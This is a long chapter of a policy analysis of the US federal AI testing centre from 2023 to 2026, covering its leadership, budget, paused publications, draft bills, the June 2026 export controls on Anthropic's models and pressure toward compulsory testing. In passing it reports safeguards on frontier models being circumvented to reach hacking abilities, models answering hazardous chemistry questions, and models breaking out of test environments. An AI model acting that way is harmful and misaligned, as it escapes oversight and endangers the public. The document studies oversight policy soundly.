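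All four schemes had a body ready to take over at least part of the work, so the table can't show whether having one makes a law more likely. The amount carried over varied. Britain kept the drug committee's two-stage review, much of its structure and its chairman. The FDA built a new system for cosmetics and stopped taking voluntary filings in March 2023 (FDA, 2023). Citeline's *FDA Sunsets VCRP, Will Launch New Portal For Mandatory Cosmetics Registration* reports that this dismayed many people in the industry, who had hoped the agency would transfer fifty years of data or at least preserve it.

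## The US federal testing centre from 2023 to 2026

Like Britain's drug committee, the US centre runs a voluntary scheme, in which developers submit models for testing though no law requires it. But the British government wanted a statute from the start and treated its committee as a stopgap. The US centre has served two administrations with different ideas of its purpose, and neither gave it power over developers. It has had three names since 2023 and three heads in 2026, while its yearly appropriation has stayed at $10 million.

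### From safety to national security

When the Commerce Department opened the centre as the AI Safety Institute, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the Biden administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News. The new office had some money, skilled staff and whatever information the developers chose to hand over, but no legal authority.

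Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the centre's name and mandate in June 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign AI. The centre became "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial systems, according to *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a web page from Purdue University, a partner.

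Under its current duties, as listed by NIST, the centre must focus its tests on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, compare American models with those of adversaries, and help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This last duty is odd for an office that some people hope will become a base for regulation at home, but it applies only to foreign rules, and most of the testing would be useful to a regulator anyway.

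The centre was renamed in a year when federal science agencies lost nearly an eighth of their staff. Staff left the centre too, though ABC News does not say when or how many. By December 2025 it was recruiting again. Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that NIST wanted experts as employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofits, because the administration's AI Action Plan had given the centre seventeen tasks.

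### Three heads between April and July

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days later, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, Transformer reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in November.

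Raman probably has little time to spend on the centre, since its $10 million is only about half of one per cent of the $1.85 billion NIST received for fiscal 2026. An acting head also can't easily promise recruits that their work will continue.

Burns's removal may have done more lasting damage to recruitment. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a developer or work closely with one. If a past job at the wrong company can end an appointment within a week, some of the best candidates will not apply. The centre was already at a disadvantage on pay. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract talented people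 for "tours of duty", or short spells in government. That could work for running tests, but it would make it harder to keep staff who know how the rest of the government reaches decisions.

### The pause in publication

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says the pause would last while officials carried out a new executive order. The order had put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help others do the same, but a general pause also stops reports that carry no such danger.

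Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, raised one of the first objections in Congress. On 30 June he wrote to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in a letter printed in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers and developers, and he pointed to the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ABC News dates Congress's questions about the pause to August, after Budd's letter. He wrote to two White House officials instead of the commerce secretary, which suggests that he thought the decision was theirs.

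During the pause, the centre still assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. It finished the 21-page assessment by 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, open-weight meaning that anyone can download and run it, and that its overall abilities were similar to those of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models had, but NIST (2026) warned that people who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

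NIST released the assessment on 17 July, weeks after the reported order to stop. Either the pause exempted Chinese models or somebody made an exception. The centre has also kept issuing guidance under its newest name. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps people do things they couldn't do unaided. It has published practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

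ABC News's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The missing reports seem to be mainly those on American models. But those reports are the most relevant to a later rule, because an American regulator would oversee American models. Members of Congress can still ask for private briefings, though IFP describes briefings on frontier AI as infrequent and often "high-level and sanitized".

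The pause also makes the centre's work harder to judge. Transformer noticed that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. Outsiders can't tell whether the US testers found less or reported their findings privately. An advisory office that can't publish has lost its main way of putting pressure on a company. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no legal powers, but it could embarrass Microsoft in 2024 because anyone could read its report.

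### CAISSI and the White House

The centre was probably renamed a second time at the end of September 2026. NIST's old web page on AI now has the new term as its title (*Super intelligence*, 2017), and NIST last edited the page on 30 September. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October.

Some of the centre's technical work continued under all three of its names. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, released a chemistry test called DualChem, the first result of a partnership it formed with the centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose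 and answered it anyway. Their willingness to answer didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit, although the researchers had expected it to.

A future regulator could use a test like DualChem, especially since Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in advance. DualChem is therefore modest evidence for the platform claim. However, part of the expertise behind it belongs to Scale. The government chose the subject and worked with the company on the design, but the centre might struggle to build the next test alone if the partnership ended.

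In the autumn of 2026 Reuters relayed the plan to move three senior officials to the White House, and the Associated Press reported the request that staff answer informally to an office there. Neither step formally transfers the centre, which still belongs to NIST. But Reuters also relayed that around April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him. The White House removed Burns at around the same time, so the informal reporting line looks more like the latest step in a gradual change than a sudden one.

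Critics fear for the centre's independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Political officials had already removed one director and stopped the centre from publishing in the spring and summer. These events support the critics' concern but do not show that anyone has changed a test result.

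Others hope the centre will gain influence and money, and its small part in the decision on Anthropic's models gives them an argument. A White House official told The Information, in the report Reuters relayed, that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the White House's AI decisions. If the White House will make those decisions anyway, a tester at NIST can be independent and still have no effect on them.

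The earlier invented example helps show what the choice depends on. In it, a tester learns a difficult skill only if its expected value exceeds 30 out of 100. At NIST she might have a 0.9 chance of staying and a 0.2 chance of being heeded, so the skill is worth 18 and she doesn't learn it. Under the White House her chance of staying might fall to 0.5 while her chance of being heeded rises to 0.7, so the skill is worth 35 and she learns it. But if the president's aides act only on welcome findings, and half of hers are unwelcome, the value drops to 17.5, slightly less than at NIST.

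The move could strengthen the centre if the White House is willing to hear bad news about American companies. The record so far is not encouraging, although Kratsios, who would be one of the two people in charge, told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A permanent director with technical standing or a return to publishing on American models would be a better sign than another supportive remark.

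### What the centre has to spend

Published figures for the centre's budget run from $10 million to $100 million because they measure different things.

| Yearly amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Provided |
| About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| $20 million | Authorisation in the House bill | Not law |
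| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | Estimate |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Awaiting Congress |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | Estimate |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft and a withdrawn amendment | Not law |

The statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for work through the centre. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the centre and still followed the instruction.

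The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. IFP notes that the loan predates the 2025 renaming and was mainly for building tests and advising agencies on safe use of AI, a narrower purpose than the centre's present mission. It covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September. If Congress provides $10 million again, the centre will have a third less to spend than before. ABC News's November figure of $10 million a year is consistent with the loan having ended.

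President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 would give the centre much more money, combining an $11 million base with $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and studies of Chinese ones. IFP notes that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos, so it does not reflect the alarm that followed. Congress has until 11 December to decide, and the Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its draft bill covering NIST until November, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

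IFP reached $84 million, the same figure that Watney gives, by pricing the centre's tasks one at a time. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and monitoring AI and running the tests another $13.7 million. Bringing experts into government and sharing the results would add $13.7 million. The remaining $32 million would pay for computing, contracts, managers and support staff. IFP favours a larger centre, so its estimate is partly an argument for one, but it shows its assumptions and consulted organisations that do similar work. In IFP's $26 million version, the centre would run basic tests and drop many secondary tasks.

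Staff numbers are harder to establish, as Transformer reports only that the centre has less than a third of the British institute's staff. IFP's cost assumptions allow a rough estimate. They start with about $350,000 a year per employee, including overheads, and add 10% for other costs. They then add 10% of that subtotal for contracts and 8% for computing, bringing the total to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $15 million supports about 33 people and $10 million about 22. If the centre spent nothing on contracts or computing, the larger budget could support about 39. The actual team could be larger because these estimates exclude guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies.

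By any of these figures, the centre is small enough for a few departures to matter. Three senior officials would be about a tenth of a staff of 33, and probably a much larger share of the people who know how to run a difficult evaluation.

By August, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. Research on policy feedback would predict this kind of backing from a group that finds the office useful in its present form. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would still support a centre that could block a release.

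### Three attempts to write the centre into law

Members of Congress have drafted three measures that would establish the centre in law. None has been enacted, and any bill that has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | What it would give the centre | Main limits | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | A place in White House talks on AI | No regulatory power; ends after five years | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
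| Great American AI Act | Power to license model auditors | Developers need not follow auditors' advice | Draft; not introduced by July 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | A list of 17 functions | Voluntary standards; no new enforcement power | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |

The House bill got furthest and won a unanimous vote, but a House rule limited how much money it could authorise. Under the rule, an introduced bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, and Transformer reports that the ceiling for the centre was $20 million. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment for $100 million conflicted with that rule. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but, Roll Call reports, did not want to endanger the bill's progress.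 As a result, both parties backed a bill that would authorise $7 million less than the president had requested for the coming year.

The mid-June draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoint the centre's director. The director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the White House could have removed Burns just as quickly under the bill. The draft allows the director to publish assessments but doesn't require it, so officials could still have pressured the director to stop publishing them.

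The bill would do more to include the centre in decisions. Under the June draft, the director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. That would have let the testers take part in discussions during the dispute over Anthropic's models, although nobody would have had to follow their advice. The secretary could also pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which would help with recruitment. Congress would get a yearly report on the centre's budget and staffing gaps.

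The June draft also allows the secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. The study is optional, although Transformer describes it as something the bill calls for. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War, because the Commerce Department exists to promote business. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise. A move would take time, and the centre would probably lose some staff. It could also lose access to NIST's standards experts.

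The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closest to making the centre a regulator. It would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Developers would not have to act on an auditor's findings, but they would need a licensed auditor, so the centre would for the first time control something they need.

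The draft that would grant this licensing power would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats found that provision too broad. According to Transformer, it all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress, and the sponsors have tried to pass less contentious parts separately. The bill to codify the centre overlaps with the draft but leaves out the licensing power. This pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build on the centre, because the provisions that everyone could accept were those that did not restrict developers.

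The Senate measure is weaker than either. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), by Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would make the centre's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. Some of the 17 functions it gives the centre would suit a testing office, such as organising attempts to break a model's safeguards. Others, such as listing occupations that deserve priority in training, have little to do with testing. The railroad commission's experience suggests that a small office should be wary of such duties, because it will get the blame if it performs them badly.

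The Senate text would also restrict information more tightly than the House bill, which would ban its regulatory use. Only the company and the centre could see confidential material that the company had volunteered, and the company would decide what counted as confidential. The centre could share combined results with identifying details removed, though there might not be much to share with only a handful of frontier developers. Developers might tell the centre more under these terms, but a later regulator would have to ask for the same information again.

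### Survival without growth

Of the four parts of capacity, the centre has kept its expertise best. It assessed GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of the model's release, which would have been very hard if it had lost most of its testers. In mid-2026 its senior staff still included Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI. Developers also continued to give it access to models, though they could stop. Its funding has barely changed since 2024, while the models and its list of tasks have grown. It still has no authority over developers.

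Most of the centre's losses would not show up in its headcount or budget. It can no longer count on publishing what it finds about American models, and it has no settled leader to defend it inside the government. The June executive order also gave the classified cyber tests, which might have made the centre more powerful, to stronger agencies. But Reuters reports that the centre has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before deployment, so the White House has not shut it out.

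The office was hollowed out by losing control over what its experts could say and to whom, rather than by losing the experts themselves, as usually happens. Most of them stayed, at least until the autumn. This damage is easier to repair, because a new administration could lift the pause and appoint a director within weeks, whereas rebuilding a team of testers would take years. Repair would be much harder if the testers left first.

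The centre's survival is weaker evidence for the platform claim than it may appear. At a 5% yearly risk of abolition, the estimate for a young office without a statute, 86 offices in 100 would last three years. The centre's lack of power may also have protected it. The Trump administration objected to regulation, and the centre did not regulate, so the administration had little reason to risk political opposition by closing it. If that is right, the centre would have to overcome the weakness that helped it survive before it could be useful to a stronger rule.

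One case is also not enough to show why 2026 went so badly. Perhaps a White House can control any office that exists by a department's decision if it wants to, in which case every testing office without a statute faces the same risk. Or perhaps the trouble came largely from this White House's quarrel with Anthropic, which led the centre to lose a director and drew political officials into its work. In that case the centre was mostly unlucky, and might have done considerably better if its new director had come from another company.

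## Whether voluntary model testing in the US has become compulsory

No US law requires developers to submit their models to the US centre for testing. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, invoked export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for every customer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. Since June, developers have had reason to wonder what would happen to them if they refused a test.

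### The testing agreements

The centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, a profile of the office. Both companies agreed to give it access to their models. That November, the centre and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under such an agreement, the centre assesses a developer's model and gives feedback, which the developer has no legal duty to act on.

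In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the White House was changing its mind about oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes officials' alarm at Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws very quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. The White House began to consider vetting new models before release, and people at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They were referring to the White House's plans, not the centre's agreements, but the same companies were involved in both.

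Later that month the department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements, so the public lost the official description of what three of the five companies had promised. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The removal didn't cancel the agreements, and the centre continued testing. The White House may have wanted to make such announcements itself, since one official had told Axios that any policy news would "come directly from the president", but this is a guess.

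### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May, Trump rejected a draft order on vetting AI models hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group, a lobbying firm. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

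The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
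3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems.

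The 30 days run before the model's release to the trusted partners, though accounts of the order often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If they had it for two months, the public could wait three months from the day the government first received it.

The centre has a minor role in this procedure. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, about the design of the whole scheme. But the NSA's director sets the threshold, and the order names several officials to consult on it, none from the Commerce Department. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the choice of an intelligence agency significant. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and nobody outside government can comment on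 the threshold as they could on an ordinary federal standard. The NSA's expertise in breaking into networks is a good reason to involve it. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring it under the order.

Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as their legal basis for demanding a licence, but the clause doesn't guarantee that developers will never need one. Another clause preserves departments' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

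### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence to export a named item. The department sends these letters fairly regularly and does not publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they usually stop sales of computer chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and wider public restrictions often follow.

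Anthropic's letter was far broader. According to Mayer Brown's legal alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide, and the export control cut off American users too.

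The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to abilities such as finding unknown security flaws and writing code to exploit them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

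Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

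The commitments matter more than the controls in judging whether testing has become compulsory. The June letter restricted who could use two existing models but did not require anyone to test them. To get those models back on sale, Anthropic made a promise about models it had not yet released. No statute or regulation requires the company to keep that promise, but it would be odd to call it voluntary.

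### What the centre's tests contributed

According to Transformer, the centre's tests had little influence on the decision, but Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress a different impression. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences. In July he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that assessment, and named the centre (S&P Global, 2026).

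Both accounts could be accurate. The centre may have shown what the models could do once someone got past their safeguards, while other people decided how to respond. In S&P Global's report, Kessler did not go as far as saying the centre had recommended the controls.

The known details of the meetings favour Transformer's version. Politico listed Lutnick and Kessler among the officials in the first discussions, but not Chris Fall, then the centre's head. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. If the centre wrote a report on the models, the June pause in publication kept it from the public, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence justified a worldwide restriction.

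The tests were certainly useful to the department afterwards. Members of Congress suspected that a business leader's complaint had prompted the letter, and Kessler could point them to a respected technical office. This is a less welcome use of expertise, because the centre can lend credibility to a decision without having much say in it.

Kessler's bureau relied on the centre for technical assessment but was far better funded. It was seeking $301 million for enforcement, about 30 times the centre's yearly appropriation.

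### Doubts about the legal basis

The June letter was based on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that either provision reaches this far. The 2018 act covers "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Blueprints for a missile engine would clearly qualify, but it is harder to say what Fable is necessary for, and the letter named no such item. A 2025 Biden administration rule had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. No earlier control had treated the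 model itself as technology.

Remote access raises a separate difficulty, because a customer in Toronto who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. But a pending bill is fairly weak evidence of what existing law means, because its sponsors may only want to remove doubt. The published opinions are a bigger problem for the government, since companies have relied on them for years.

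The letter's geographical reach is the hardest part to defend. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and citizens of every other US ally.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. Kessler defended the procedure on the grounds that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. The government can therefore use the power quickly, which is valuable if a model on general release can help people break into networks. But the power also lets officials act against one company without showing that its competitors' models are any safer.

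Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a grudge, because the War Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The government could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its criteria. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

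Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department has since lifted the controls, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The legal questions could then stay open until another company gets a letter.

The bureau had a more orderly way to use the same law. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a control based on them, using an existing category for new technologies. Every developer would then know which models the control covered. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on model releases, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

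### GPT-5.6 and the cost of saying no

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying that it had previewed its models for the government, was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The company called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a "repeatable process". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company thought optimal. Transformer reports that the government later approved a wider release, and that the centre again had only a peripheral part in the decision.

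There is no sign that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's, but it could still see what might happen. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's procedure.

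That answer links the order to the export power. The order itself required no licence and set no penalty for declining to take part, but the head of the licensing bureau told Congress what might happen to a company that declined. Developers had to plan for that threat, even though his remark was not a regulation and a court might stop him from acting on it.

A hypothetical calculation suggests that companies feared more than the sales they would lose during a shutdown. Suppose a new model would earn one unit a day, and giving the government a month with it delays the launch by 30 days. Cooperating then costs 30 units. If the company refuses and receives a letter that takes the model offline for 18 days, as happened with Fable, it loses 18 units. On those numbers, refusing is cheaper even if the letter is certain to come. But a company that receives a letter can't know that the shutdown will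 last only 18 days, and some customers will not return to a product that disappeared overnight. Cooperating may also cost much less than 30 units, since a developer can use the month to finish its own tests. OpenAI's choice makes sense if it considered these risks and benefits as well as lost sales.

British drug makers submitted to Dunlop's committee in the 1960s partly because they feared a statute. American developers in 2026 could receive a letter on any day, on grounds the government might not publish. That threat is a stronger reason to cooperate, but it leaves a company less sure how much cooperation is enough.

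### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

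The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could apparently meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract with an auditor.

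The accord goes further than the centre's agreements. It includes Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five developers with announced testing agreements, and it covers how a company manages risk as well as what a model can do. But the companies will hire the auditors. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work is less free to report bad news than a government tester, provided the tester's superiors don't interfere.

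The centre has no visible role in this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Stan names four other officials who attended the December meeting, none of them from the centre. The government could still ask the centre to set standards for the auditors, which would be similar to the licensing role that the draft Great American AI Act would have given it. Otherwise a second system of checks will develop separately from the centre and make little use of what its staff have learned.

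### Three bills that would require testing

Congress has been slower than the White House. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

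*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three detailed proposals that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
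| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can block a model | Power to block dangerous models | Refusal of the approval needed for release | Order from the commerce secretary |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Licence for advanced models | Binding, set by the government |
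| Named power for the centre | None in Hashim and colleagues' account | None in Hashim and colleagues' account | Limits on the pace of development |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill, built from the parts of the draft Great American AI Act that dealt with frontier models. The original bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with her, has not formally joined the revision.

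The Great American AI Act draft would have given the centre its licensing role and let it collect fees from the auditors and large developers, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The fees would have made the centre less dependent on yearly appropriations, as New York's fees should do for its new office.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. The centre, which currently cannot make a developer answer a letter, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

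If Congress passed that provision, it would be the clearest American case of a weak office being put in charge of a strong rule, but it wouldn't show that the office had brought the rule about. The sponsors give recent incidents, such as models breaking out of test environments, and experts' warnings as the reasons for their bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). At most, the centre would have given them somewhere to put the power and some idea of how testing works.

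The centre would also need many more people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement would be only as binding as the centre's capacity allows, because the centre would have to keep up with every frontier release. Its present appropriation can support roughly 22 employees, enough to place four evaluators in each of five companies and leave two for everything else. The institute still thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors, which doesn't yet exist.

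Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors will also have to start again when the new Congress meets in January. If the act became law on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029. Until then, the secretary would have a clear power to stop a model but not the testing system meant to inform its use. That is close to the position in June 2026, though with a firmer legal basis.

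A new statute could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. This could happen because the export power is broad and vague, and almost any careful statute that replaced it would be narrower. Developers who have seen that power used may support a new law for this reason.

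### Three routes to compulsion

Testing could become compulsory if Congress passed a new statute, if an agency used a power it already held for another purpose, or if officials made formally voluntary requests that companies were afraid to refuse. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute. The Commerce Department had used an old power once, against one company for 18 days, to restrict access to models, not to order a test. Pressure had been the most common route. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a request, and Anthropic made promises about future models to get restrictions on its current ones lifted.

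The accord belongs in the same group, though less clearly. Six large companies accepted the deadlines, and some may have wanted to reassure the public or prevent stricter laws. Nobody has reported a threat against a company that declined to sign.

Testing in the United States is therefore still voluntary in law, but the largest developers can't safely treat it as optional. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but the practice is less settled than they suggest. A licensing system has published conditions and applies to every company above a threshold, whereas in June the government made one demand of Anthropic and another of OpenAI within two weeks.

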